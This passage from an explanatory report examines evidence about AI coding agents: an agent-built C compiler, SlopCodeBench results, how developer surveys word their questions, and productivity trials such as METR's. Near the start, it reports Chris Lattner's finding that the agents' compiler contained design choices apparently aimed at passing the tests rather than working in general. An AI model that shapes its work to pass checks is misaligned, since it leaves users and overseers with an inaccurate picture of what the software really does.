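Public reaction was also divided. *evaluating claude c compiler* (2026) describes one camp that saw a great feat of autonomous work and another that called C compilers a "solved problem" with endless examples in the training data. In a forum thread, *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, one commenter called the project impressive but especially well suited to AI, because the agents could check their own work with certainty. Another suggested that the agents may have failed at the assembler and linker, which should be easier to write than a compiler, because they had no ready-made tests for those parts.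 That is plausible, but Carlini also mentions that the agents started on the assembler and linker last.

Chris Lattner, who earlier built the C compiler Clang, read the agents' code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called it "real progress, a milestone for the industry" and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

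Carlini and Lattner disagree about what "from scratch" means. Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access while they wrote it. Lattner argues that the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, and had in effect translated large parts of them into another language. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC too, but it limits what the project shows about programs that have no famous predecessors.

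The compiler project is strong evidence that agents with thorough tests and a reference program can write a very large program that mostly works. The claim that AI can now replace GCC would be inflated. But this compiler can compile Linux, so it would be just as wrong to conclude from its faulty linker that AI can't write a compiler.

Agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried to build another large program, a web browser. They wrote its rendering engine, the part that turns a web page's code into what the user sees. Thillen and colleagues, citing an account by Lin, write that the agents made notable early progress but effectively stalled, unable to keep extending their own code.

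### What happens as requirements are added

Two large projects are too few to show how often agents get stuck on their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem with 36 smaller programs. The agent writes a first version of each program, then receives new requirements in stages called checkpoints, 196 across all the programs. At each checkpoint, it starts a new conversation and sees only the new requirements and its existing code. The agent therefore has to build on its own earlier decisions, whereas benchmarks of feature implementation usually have agents extend code that people wrote.

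One program searches source code. The first version has to search Python files, and later checkpoints add other languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that writes its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues count successes in three ways. The strictest requires the program to pass every test for the new requirements and all earlier ones. The second leaves out the tests for earlier requirements. The most lenient includes only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification explicitly describes or shows. The table gives each count as a share of the 196 checkpoints. The GPT-5.5 scores come from the original paper, and the newer ones from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*.

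| Model | All tests so far (%) | All new tests (%) | Core new tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 |

None of the 15 models in the original paper completed all the checkpoints of any program. But the strictest count can make one mistake look like many, because an agent that mishandles a rare case at the first checkpoint and never corrects it also fails every later checkpoint. The agents never see the tests or learn which ones failed. The library's staff, however, would complain about a broken renewal, and the agent could then fix it. The 16.3 percent is therefore probably too low for a team that reports faults as it finds them.

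In some ways, the benchmark is also easier than maintaining a product. No program had more than eight checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each. There were no users with months of stored data that a change could damage.

Success on the core tests fell from 64.6 percent to 35.5 percent as the programs progressed. The later requirements may have been harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the agents' earlier code was to blame. ViBench provides a more useful comparison. Models did better at adding features to a stable existing app than at building a new one, but seven of the nine did worse when extending their own code.

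Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of "erosion" shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated:

mass of a function = number of separate paths through it × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions

Suppose the library's app has one 100-line function with 16 paths that handles all the loan rules. Its mass is 16 × 10, or 160. Four other functions have 25 lines and two paths each, so each has a mass of 2 × 5, or 10. The erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. If an agent split the long function into four with 25 lines and four paths each, the erosion would drop to zero, even if the split was arbitrary and made the code no easier to follow.

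A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the repositories, and average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers chose the wasteful patterns partly from habits they had seen in AI-written code. The erosion comparison doesn't have that problem, but erosion also rose in 53 percent of the human repositories.

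The claim that AI writes code twice as eroded as people's also depends on the instructions the AI is given. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human figure. Most of the models that received such instructions started with better code, but it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The number of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed all the tests fell from 29 to 18. With the same instructions, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote cleaner code and still passed all the tests at 22 checkpoints, as many as before.

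## What developer surveys measure when they name a task

Respondents to a developer survey usually get only a word such as "debugging", and each thinks of an example that nobody else sees. A benchmark contains specific tasks, so anyone who doubts what "debugging" means there can look up the bugs.

Suppose a survey asks, "Do you use AI for debugging?" A programmer at a town library ticks yes because an agent once corrected the date comparison behind the overdue notices. A specialist who has spent a month on a hospital records system that freezes every few weeks also ticks yes, having once asked a chatbot what a line in a log meant. A third programmer ticks no, having given an agent a hard bug in 2024, got nowhere and never tried again. The published result is that two in three developers use AI for debugging, although AI fixed only one of the three bugs.

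One person's answer can also depend on which example comes to mind. A developer might think of a typical bug that took five minutes to fix, or of one that took a week.

Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as success. "AI is good at debugging" may mean that it fixed a bug without help, or that its wrong guesses gave the developer an idea.

### Use, usefulness and trust

More than 30,000 people took the 2026 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers who work with AI mainly use it to generate code in familiar areas (67 percent) and to debug (61 percent). Only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones real users depend on.

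The answer option behind the 61 percent seems to be broader than debugging. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a training company's summary of the same survey, words it as "Debugging, troubleshooting, or refactoring". A developer who uses AI to refactor code but never to debug it could tick that option and be counted in a headline figure about debugging. Ardan Labs gives the share as 63.8 percent. Its other figure for the same question is also two or three points higher than Stack Overflow's, perhaps because the two accounts cover different groups of respondents.

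"Troubleshooting" also appears in the option about production systems, so the hospital's specialist could tick either or both. The low figure for production systems suggests that most AI debugging happens before software reaches users. The figure is poor evidence that AI fails on live systems, because some respondents may not run any, and others may work for companies that don't give AI access to their live systems.

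Stack Overflow also asked how useful AI is. Ardan Labs reports that 73 percent rated it useful or very useful for debugging and refactoring. That is a larger share than use it for such work, so either different groups answered the two questions or some people rated help they don't currently use.

A third question, about trust, named no task. Stack Overflow (2026) published these answers from 14,304 people, fewer than half of those who took the survey.

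| Respondents trust AI output | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6 |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3 |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3 |
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0 |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3 |

One could use this table to report that either 7 percent or 87 percent of developers trust AI. Stack Overflow reported 87 percent, the sum of the first four rows, as having "some level of trust" and called it a huge increase from 31 percent the year before. That comparison is doubtful because someone who trusts AI only after checking its work counts as trusting here, but could reasonably choose "somewhat distrust" on a plain scale from trust to distrust.

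Stack Overflow also describes the 48 percent as people who trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks". The option they chose mentions verification but not risk, and "low-risk" was a separate option. The difference matters for debugging. A fault in how the library calculates fines is high-risk, but good tests may make a fix easy to verify. A theory about why the hospital's system freezes may be impossible to verify for weeks.

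Survey wording can also change between years. According to Our World in Data, Stack Overflow asked from 2023 to 2025 whether people used AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked respondents to tick the kinds of AI tools or agents they used "in your role at work". A programmer who uses a chatbot only for e-mail could now count as an AI user, while a student who uses an agent for coursework might no longer count. Our World in Data also warns that frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see the survey, so its respondents are not a random sample of developers.

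### Reliance and willingness

DORA, a research programme at Google, studies how software teams work. According to its *Survey Questions*, DORA asked respondents in 2025 "how much have you relied on AI for each of the following tasks" in the last three months. The list has separate entries for debugging, code review, creating test cases and calendar management.

Reliance on AI is relative to how much of a task a developer does. Suppose one developer fixed two bugs in three months, both with AI, and another fixed 200, 20 with AI. On DORA's scale for overall reliance, which runs from "Not at all" to "A great deal", the first would probably choose the top answer and the second "A little", even though the second used AI on ten times as many bugs.

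JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the company's yearly developer survey, covers AI use and lists the tasks developers would be most and least likely to delegate to AI. It reports that they would like to hand over mundane work but stay in control of creative and complex work. This division is harder to apply to debugging than to most tasks, because developers can't tell whether a bug is mundane until someone has found its cause.

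A hypothetical programmer uses AI on a tenth of their bugs, all small, finds it a great help with those, and checks every fix. They would gladly hand over all the dull bugs but want to keep the interesting ones. Each survey would record a different part of this.

| What the question is about | Survey | The programmer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Stack Overflow, 2026 | Yes |
| Usefulness | Stack Overflow, 2026 | Very useful |
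| Trust | Stack Overflow, 2026 | When the output is easy to verify |
| Reliance | DORA, 2025 | A little |
| Willingness | JetBrains, 2025 | Yes for dull bugs, no for interesting ones |

If every developer were like this one, a journalist could truthfully write either that all developers use AI for debugging or that they hardly rely on it. Readers couldn't learn from either headline how many bugs AI can fix.

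### A study that split the labels

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, let developers describe tasks in their own words and then separated simple, general and complex versions of the same work. They watched 13 developers each work for 45 minutes on tasks of their own choice, then interviewed them. Another 99 completed a survey. All had at least three years of professional experience.

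The study ran from August to October 2025, when the observed developers mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. For the survey, the researchers invited 4,141 people recently active in AI-related GitHub repositories, and 249 responded. They deliberately looked for people interested in AI, so the answers are probably more favourable to AI than those of developers in general.

Most of the questions were open-ended. Respondents described their last task with agents, which parts the agents had handled well or poorly, and which kinds of work they preferred to do with and without agents. The researchers sorted the tasks respondents mentioned into 89 kinds and counted how many responses presented each kind as suitable or unsuitable for agents. These are some of the counts.

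| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refactoring, modifying or cleaning up code | 14 | 0 |
| General refactoring or code improvement | 18 | 3 |
| Complex refactoring or improving architecture | 1 | 4 |
| Simple debugging or simple fixes | 12 | 3 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Starting or setting up a new project | 10 | 4 |
| Integrating with existing code or handling old code | 3 | 17 |

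With a single label for refactoring, the researchers would have counted 33 favourable mentions and 7 unfavourable ones. All but one of the favourable mentions concerned simple or general refactoring. Complex refactoring drew more unfavourable mentions than favourable ones, and one respondent avoided using agents for "complicated, many-step, boundary-crossing changes across codebases".

"Debugging" also covers different tasks. One respondent liked agents for "simple bug fixes" but preferred to do "bug fixing" without them. Another found an agent highly effective when they could point it to a specific failing test, so somebody had already noticed and reproduced the bug. Too few people mentioned complex debugging for the researchers to report a count, so the study doesn't show whether agents are good at it.

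The paper gives two counts for simple debugging, 12 to 3 in one paragraph and 14 to 0 in the next. The second matches the count for simple refactoring, so it is probably a copying mistake. With either count, respondents viewed simple debugging more favourably than debugging in general.

The last three rows show that "building an app" can hide a similar division. Respondents who mentioned prototypes unanimously thought agents suitable for them, and a small prototype has no existing code to fit into. Most changes to a finished product have to fit into existing code, and respondents mostly thought agents did this badly.

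### Why mentions are not success rates

Huang and colleagues counted responses, not refactoring attempts, so 18 to 3 doesn't mean that agents succeed at 86 percent of refactoring. A favourable mention counted the same whether the developer had refactored with an agent once or a hundred times.

Nobody asked respondents specifically about refactoring, either. At least 78 of the 99 never mentioned general refactoring. They may have thought agents were good at it, thought they were bad at it, or never tried using them for it, and the count doesn't distinguish between these cases.

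Some of the mentions were about preference. A developer may want to design a system without an agent because they enjoy the work or will have to answer for the result. That survey response lowers the agent's count even if the agent could have done the work well.

The split by difficulty may also be partly circular, because it relies on respondents' own descriptions. A developer is more likely to call a bug simple if an agent fixed it in two minutes than if the agent failed on it for an hour. Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by rating difficulty before any agent tries the task, as OpenAI did with the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified.

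Some of the classifications are based on so few mentions that one more could change them. Huang and colleagues called a kind of work "maybe unsuitable" if unfavourable mentions outnumbered favourable ones by at least 2.5 to 1, a threshold they chose by judgement. Complex refactoring had four unfavourable mentions and one favourable mention, and a second favourable one would have moved it into the "controversial" group.

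The counts still show that experienced users, most of whom wanted agents to work, distinguished sharply between versions of the same task. Their reports also match the refactoring benchmarks, where agents did much better at single steps than at changes across many files.

### What "suitable" meant in practice

In the observations, the developers kept much of the work for themselves. All 13 supervised the implementation in some way, and nine carefully reviewed every change. Two developers made plans of about 70 steps but never let an agent carry out more than six at once. The typical developer asked for about two steps per prompt.

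Survey respondents rated agents 4.7 out of 6 on average for suitability to their latest task, but also reported modifying the agents' code about half the time. "Agents are suitable for refactoring" therefore seems to mean that agents help with refactoring when an experienced developer plans, divides up and checks the work. A manager who reads it as a claim about unsupervised agents would expect too much of them.

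One observed developer's task was to improve a chatbot and refactor its code. He made the changes himself and used the agent to explain the program's architecture. He was annoyed when it edited a file without instructions. He could truthfully say in a survey that he uses AI for refactoring, although he didn't use any code the agent wrote.

Another developer described a much larger success. He had used agents to move a program to React (a popular library for building user interfaces) in three days, and thought it would have taken him about two weeks alone. He didn't think his team had found a single bug since. A reader who took "agents are unsuitable for big tasks" as a rule would not have tried the move. Huang and colleagues suspect it worked partly because React is so common and the existing code gave the agents something to build on.

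The paper's title also slightly overstates its evidence. Three of the 13 developers, all working outside their usual fields, let the agents lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agents' decisions and tested the running program, but their way of working was still closer to vibe coding than "they control" suggests.

### Wanting AI and using it

*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) measured developers' willingness to use AI separately from how often they used it. The survey was sent to 8,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in July 2025 and produced 860 valid responses. For each task in their area of work, respondents rated how open they were to AI support and how often they already used it. Random invitations avoid some of the bias of a survey that people find on a website, but only 15 percent responded, and all of them worked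 for a company that sells AI tools.

Respondents also rated how valuable and demanding each task was, how accountable they felt for the result, and how closely the task matched their professional identity. Developers were more open to AI, and used it more, for tasks they considered valuable or demanding, or felt accountable for. For tasks they saw as part of who they are, they were less open to AI but used it more.

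For some tasks, AI would therefore look popular in a survey about use but unwelcome in a survey about willingness. For example, a developer who takes pride in tracing hard bugs might often ask AI for hints but still not want it to trace them.

The researchers listed "Bug Fixing/Debugging" and "Refactoring & Maintenance/Updates" as separate tasks. In the Microsoft survey, someone who uses AI to install a new version of a library would therefore belong in the same group as someone who uses it to restructure a program. Stack Overflow's 2026 option apparently puts refactoring with debugging instead, so readers can't compare the two surveys' figures for refactoring.

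In *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the same 860 developers also described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. One respondent included "refactoring" in the first answer but wrote in the second, "Refactoring a system-wide feature, AI won't do it correctly." A survey with a single box for refactoring would have recorded only that this person wanted AI to do it.

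This respondent doubted AI's ability, but many others objected for different reasons. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that developers wanted AI to do the work surrounding their craft and leave the craft itself to them, even where they accepted that AI could plausibly do it. "Developers don't want AI to design systems" is therefore weak evidence that AI can't design them, and a writer who uses it to show that AI can't would deflate the claim about AI's ability. Answers about willingness also may not change when the models improve.

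### Diaries and new abilities

Most survey questions cover months of work, so the answers depend on memory. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) reduced that problem by asking 22 developers at the software company SAP to log their ordinary working days between two sets of controlled sessions. The developers wrote down when each task started and ended, and rated how productive they felt and how much mental effort the task took.

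A record like this ties the label to a particular piece of work. "Debugging, 10:15 to 10:40" can't refer to both a misspelt name and a month-long search. Researchers can also weight tasks by time, so one four-hour bug counts for more than three five-minute ones. But the developers still chose the labels and judged their own productivity, and a few days is too short to capture a bug that appears every few weeks.

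In the controlled sessions, the researchers also recorded screens, mouse movements and keystrokes while developers worked on assigned tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Using either in-code suggestions or the chat window made developers more efficient and lowered their perceived workload, but using both in one task reduced the benefit. A survey answer such as "I used Copilot for debugging" can therefore describe different ways of working, with different results. Taking part also made the developers more deliberate about how they used AI, so the study changed some of the behaviour it was measuring.

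An open question can collect experiences that no list of tasks would include, but respondents may answer a different question from the one asked. In August 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft developers whether there was "anything you can now do at work because of AI" that they couldn't do before. The paper sorts 331 answers into three groups.

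The largest group, 45 percent, described familiar work that they now did faster. One respondent wrote, "I could do everything I currently do without AI", and added that the work was now quicker. Another 36.9 percent described work that they previously could not do or that had not been worth the effort. In 12.4 percent of the answers, the new work was about AI itself, such as directing agents or setting standards for them. The remaining 5.7 percent named no specific task.

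Almost half of the 331 developers who answered described no new ability, so reporting that "331 developers described what AI newly lets them do" would inflate the result. About 122 of them, or 37 percent, described things they couldn't do before. This doesn't show that 37 percent of all developers have gained new abilities, because the researchers had invited 4,000 people, the question was optional, and people with nothing to report had little reason to answer it.

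Those answers are also hard to turn into claims about what AI can do. "I can now build an app" could mean that a developer who knows only databases has made a working prototype, or that the developer's team now maintains a product it previously couldn't afford. Choudhuri and colleagues say they report developers' stated experience, not observed performance, and note that people can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower.

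### Surveys and usage logs

Companies that provide AI tools can examine what people typed instead of asking them to remember it. Slinko and colleagues classified JetBrains sessions and found that bug fixes made up about a quarter of the messages. In Stack Overflow's survey, 61 percent of respondents reported using AI for debugging. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of people.

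A survey and a message log can give very different pictures of the same work. Suppose each of ten developers sends an agent one message a week about a bug, and one of them also sends 90 messages about a new feature. In a survey, all ten would report using AI for debugging, and one would report using it for features. In the log, 10 percent of the messages are about debugging and 90 percent are about features. The survey is the better source for how common AI debugging is, and the log is the better source for what the agent spends its time on.

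One advantage of classifying messages automatically is that the same definition applies to everyone, so the label doesn't depend on the example each developer has in mind. A classifier can also make distinctions that few people would make in a survey, such as separating requests to investigate a failure from requests to fix it. The messages also remain available, so researchers can sort them again if they decide the categories were wrong.

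But a log contains only the work that people brought to that tool. It leaves out bugs that developers fixed without AI, so it can't be used to calculate the share of debugging that involves AI. If developers give the agent only easy bugs, debugging will look easy in the log. The outcome is also often unclear from the messages alone, because a developer who stops writing may have merged the fix or given up.

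Short messages are also hard to classify. "It still happens" could continue a bug fix, an investigation or a complaint about a new feature. Survey answers can be ambiguous too. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a respondent who wanted AI to help with "Everything" in one category of work, but ruled out communicating with coworkers in answer to the next question. They therefore gave their classifiers both answers together. For a log, the equivalent is to show the classifier the earlier messages in the session.

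The classifier can be wrong even with that context, and Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check it against. For the August 2026 survey, Choudhuri and colleagues had three models code the answers, and one researcher then coded 50 of the answers without seeing the models' choices. Agreement was high, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A human check matters because several models can make the same mistake.

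In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them write security-relevant code with an AI assistant. None of the developers mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks. By combining interviews with observation, the researchers found that the developers had moved much of their thinking about security to the review stage, after the AI had written the code. Someone with only the interviews might have concluded that these developers ask AI for secure code, or, with only the prompts, that they know nothing about security.

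## What field studies of developer productivity measure

Suppose a programmer has ten bugs to fix, nine that take 20 minutes each and one that takes 20 hours. AI halves the time for each 20-minute bug but doesn't speed up the 20-hour one. The average saving per bug is 45 percent, but the total time falls only from 23 hours to 21.5, a saving of 6.5 percent. A company could accurately report either figure as "faster debugging".

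Counting finished work gives a third answer. If the programmer uses the saved hour and a half to fix more small bugs, at ten minutes each, they can fix nine. That raises the number of bugs fixed in 23 hours from 10 to 19, or by 90 percent. The increase would matter a great deal to a town library with many small complaints, but a hospital whose only bug is the 20-hour one would save no time.

Researchers who measure developers' time or output count very different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) identified 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while individual studies typically used five. Two studies that seem to disagree may therefore have measured different things. Their tasks may also have been very different, depending on whether researchers, employers or the developers themselves chose them.

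### Experiments with one set task

The best-known early figure comes from a controlled experiment with a single task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them all to write the same small JavaScript program. About half could use GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as they typed. Among those who finished, the Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the other group 161, a 55.8 percent reduction. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the confidence interval was wide, from 21 to 89 percent.

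The program was a very simplified web server, the kind of software that sends pages to browsers. The instructions were for a "toy HTTP server engine" that did not need to handle network requests. It only had to read a request written as text and return the right reply as text. Participants received some starting code and could see the 12 tests their program had to pass. Those who finished within half an hour earned 160 dollars, and those who took more than two and a half hours earned 20.

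Nobody in the experiment had to work out what a user wanted or fit a change into an old program. The result is good evidence that even an early AI tool could greatly speed up the writing of a small, new and precisely described program. Applying the 55.8 percent figure to changes in a bank's payment system would inflate the result. The wording can also deflate it. Peng and colleagues describe the Copilot group as "55.8% faster", but finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working more than twice as fast.

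According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers came from this one exercise, and every later extension to a broader population gave a lower figure.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic task. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers added a service that records messages from an imaginary product. They started from ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and had to update the tests and build files as well as the program. Half of them used three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a description. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it.

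Those averages differ by 16 percent. The paper's best estimate, which adjusts for differences between the engineers such as seniority, is 21 percent less time with AI, but the adjusted results are compatible with anything from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more. A simpler comparison of the two groups was statistically significant, so AI probably saved some time on this task, but the amount is very uncertain.

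Giving everyone the same task makes the comparison fair, since neither group can end up with easier work, but the result applies only to that task. Paradis and colleagues designed their task to take no more than three hours, so it could not have included a bug that takes 20 hours to fix. They also acknowledge that real development work often has no obvious or definitive solution.

### Pull requests as "completed tasks"

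Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer ran larger trials in which developers did their ordinary work. Each company randomly chose which developers would get Copilot first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and estimated that those who adopted Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks a week.

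A "completed task" in this study is a pull request, which might do anything from renaming a variable to adding online payments to an app. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical scope of a pull request probably stays fairly stable within a company. This assumption is reasonable for the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which suggested code but left the developer to organize the work.

If pull requests stay the same size, developers who complete 26 percent more of them in the same hours spend about 21 percent less time on each, which is about the same as Google's figure.

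The individual trials were much less conclusive than the combined figure suggests. As a rough guide, an estimate has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Company | Change in pull requests (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4 | 12.9 |
| Accenture | +17.9 | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54.0 | 42.6 |
| Combined | +26.1 | 10.3 |

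Accenture had started another trial but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42 percent of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including it would lower the combined increase to 21 percent.

The choice of measure mattered too. Across Microsoft and Accenture, commits rose by about 14 percent, which could easily be chance, while developers compiled their code 38 percent more often. More compiling might mean more work, or more trial and error with Copilot's suggestions. At Accenture, the share of attempts that compiled successfully fell by 17 percent. At Microsoft, that share hardly changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests than before.

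### METR's 2025 trial

METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, wanted to study developers' own work without relying on pull request counts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers of well-known open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits to them. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

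Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, labelled each one as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactor, and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined for each job whether the developer could use AI. Because the jobs were defined before the toss, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pull requests afterwards.

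On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The 16 developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Jobs took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 percent. A survey of them would therefore have found a substantial benefit from AI, even though their measured times were longer with it. The economists METR consulted had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and the machine-learning specialists had predicted 38 percent.

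Becker and colleagues looked for explanations for the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between tasks. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the agent's suggestions in Cursor. When they could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4 percent waiting for it. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of work. The researchers think this familiarity, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI all contributed, but they warn that 246 tasks are too few to test each explanation properly.

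The developers greatly overestimated how much AI would help, but they seem to have had some idea of where it would help most. AI did not slow them down on jobs where they expected it to save at least a third of their time.

Most of the jobs were small. METR asked the developers to choose jobs of two hours or less and to break up larger ones where they could, so a bug that took 20 hours to fix would probably have entered the trial in pieces, if at all. One participant commented, "It was the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end." The sample left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 jobs, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard.

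The 19 percent also compares the logarithms of job times rather than total hours, so a 20-minute job counts about as much as a 20-hour one. For the ten bugs at the start of this section, METR's method would give a saving of about 46 percent, although the total time fell by only 6.5 percent. Comparing average hours in METR's trial directly gives a slowdown of 34 percent, but the jobs done with AI happened to be somewhat larger by the developers' own forecasts, and the published figure corrects for that.

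### One developer's jobs

One participant maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser and has about a million lines of code. The maintainer listed 19 jobs and spent about 31 hours on them on weekends in March and April 2025. The jobs included letting programs refer to the fields of a web form by number, replacing an outside library with the project's own code, overhauling how jsdom reports errors, and writing tests for dozens of known bugs.

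The last of these shows how hard such work is to label. Programmers had already fixed many of those bugs, so the job was not a bug fix, and it was hardly a new feature, an exploration or a refactor either.

The maintainer's forecasts for individual jobs were sometimes far off, both with AI and without it.

| Job | AI | Forecast | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why some tests ran slowly | Yes | 30 minutes | 4 hours 7 minutes |
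| Write a large set of tests | Yes | 1 hour | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Fix a bug | No | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Improve the project's infrastructure | No | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |

The first two jobs took more than a quarter of the maintainer's 31 hours. Both jobs might have taken even longer without AI, so it may not have caused the overrun. A developer can't do the same job for the first time both with and without AI, so METR had to compare averages over many jobs.

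The test-writing also shows why an old project can be difficult for AI. The agent kept ignoring conventions that the neighbouring test files followed, such as putting a link to the bug report at the top, so the maintainer had to check its work continually. A small new project would have had few conventions to break. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI giving a substantial speed-up on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The claim "AI slows programmers down" would therefore understate how much AI could help someone starting a new app, even with the models of early 2025.

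### Tasks that developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were becoming common. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In the table, a negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
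|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR also calls the data an unreliable signal of how AI affects productivity, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing.

Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

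Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two, an average of 24 percent. If the developer leaves those two out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10 percent. Randomly choosing which of the submitted tasks are done with AI doesn't correct this, because the developer has already decided which tasks to submit.

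The 10 percent would be an accurate average for the tasks this developer is willing to do without AI, but a reader would probably take it as an average for all the developer's work. If better agents increase the number of tasks developers won't do without AI, those tasks disappear from the trial, and the measured saving could stay at 10 percent while the saving across all their work rises.

Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest ones, the measured average time without AI was too short, which made the time saved by AI look too small.

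Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour could record the full hour or only the few minutes spent on instructions and checking. Some participants said the finished work also differed when they used AI, for example in the number of tests or the amount of documentation. In those cases, the versions with and without AI were not quite the same task.

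METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its raw estimates are likely a lower bound. The missing tasks and developers make that plausible, but the problems with recording time and comparing quality could push the estimate either way. METR regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown.

The estimated benefit from AI was larger for the returning developers than for the new recruits, even though the recruits' projects included smaller and newer ones, where one might expect AI to help more. But the intervals around the estimates overlap so much that the trial can't show whether AI helped more with old code or new.

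In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) later used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks, and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6 percent overall. The saving was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. In the first trial, too, AI did better where developers expected it to.

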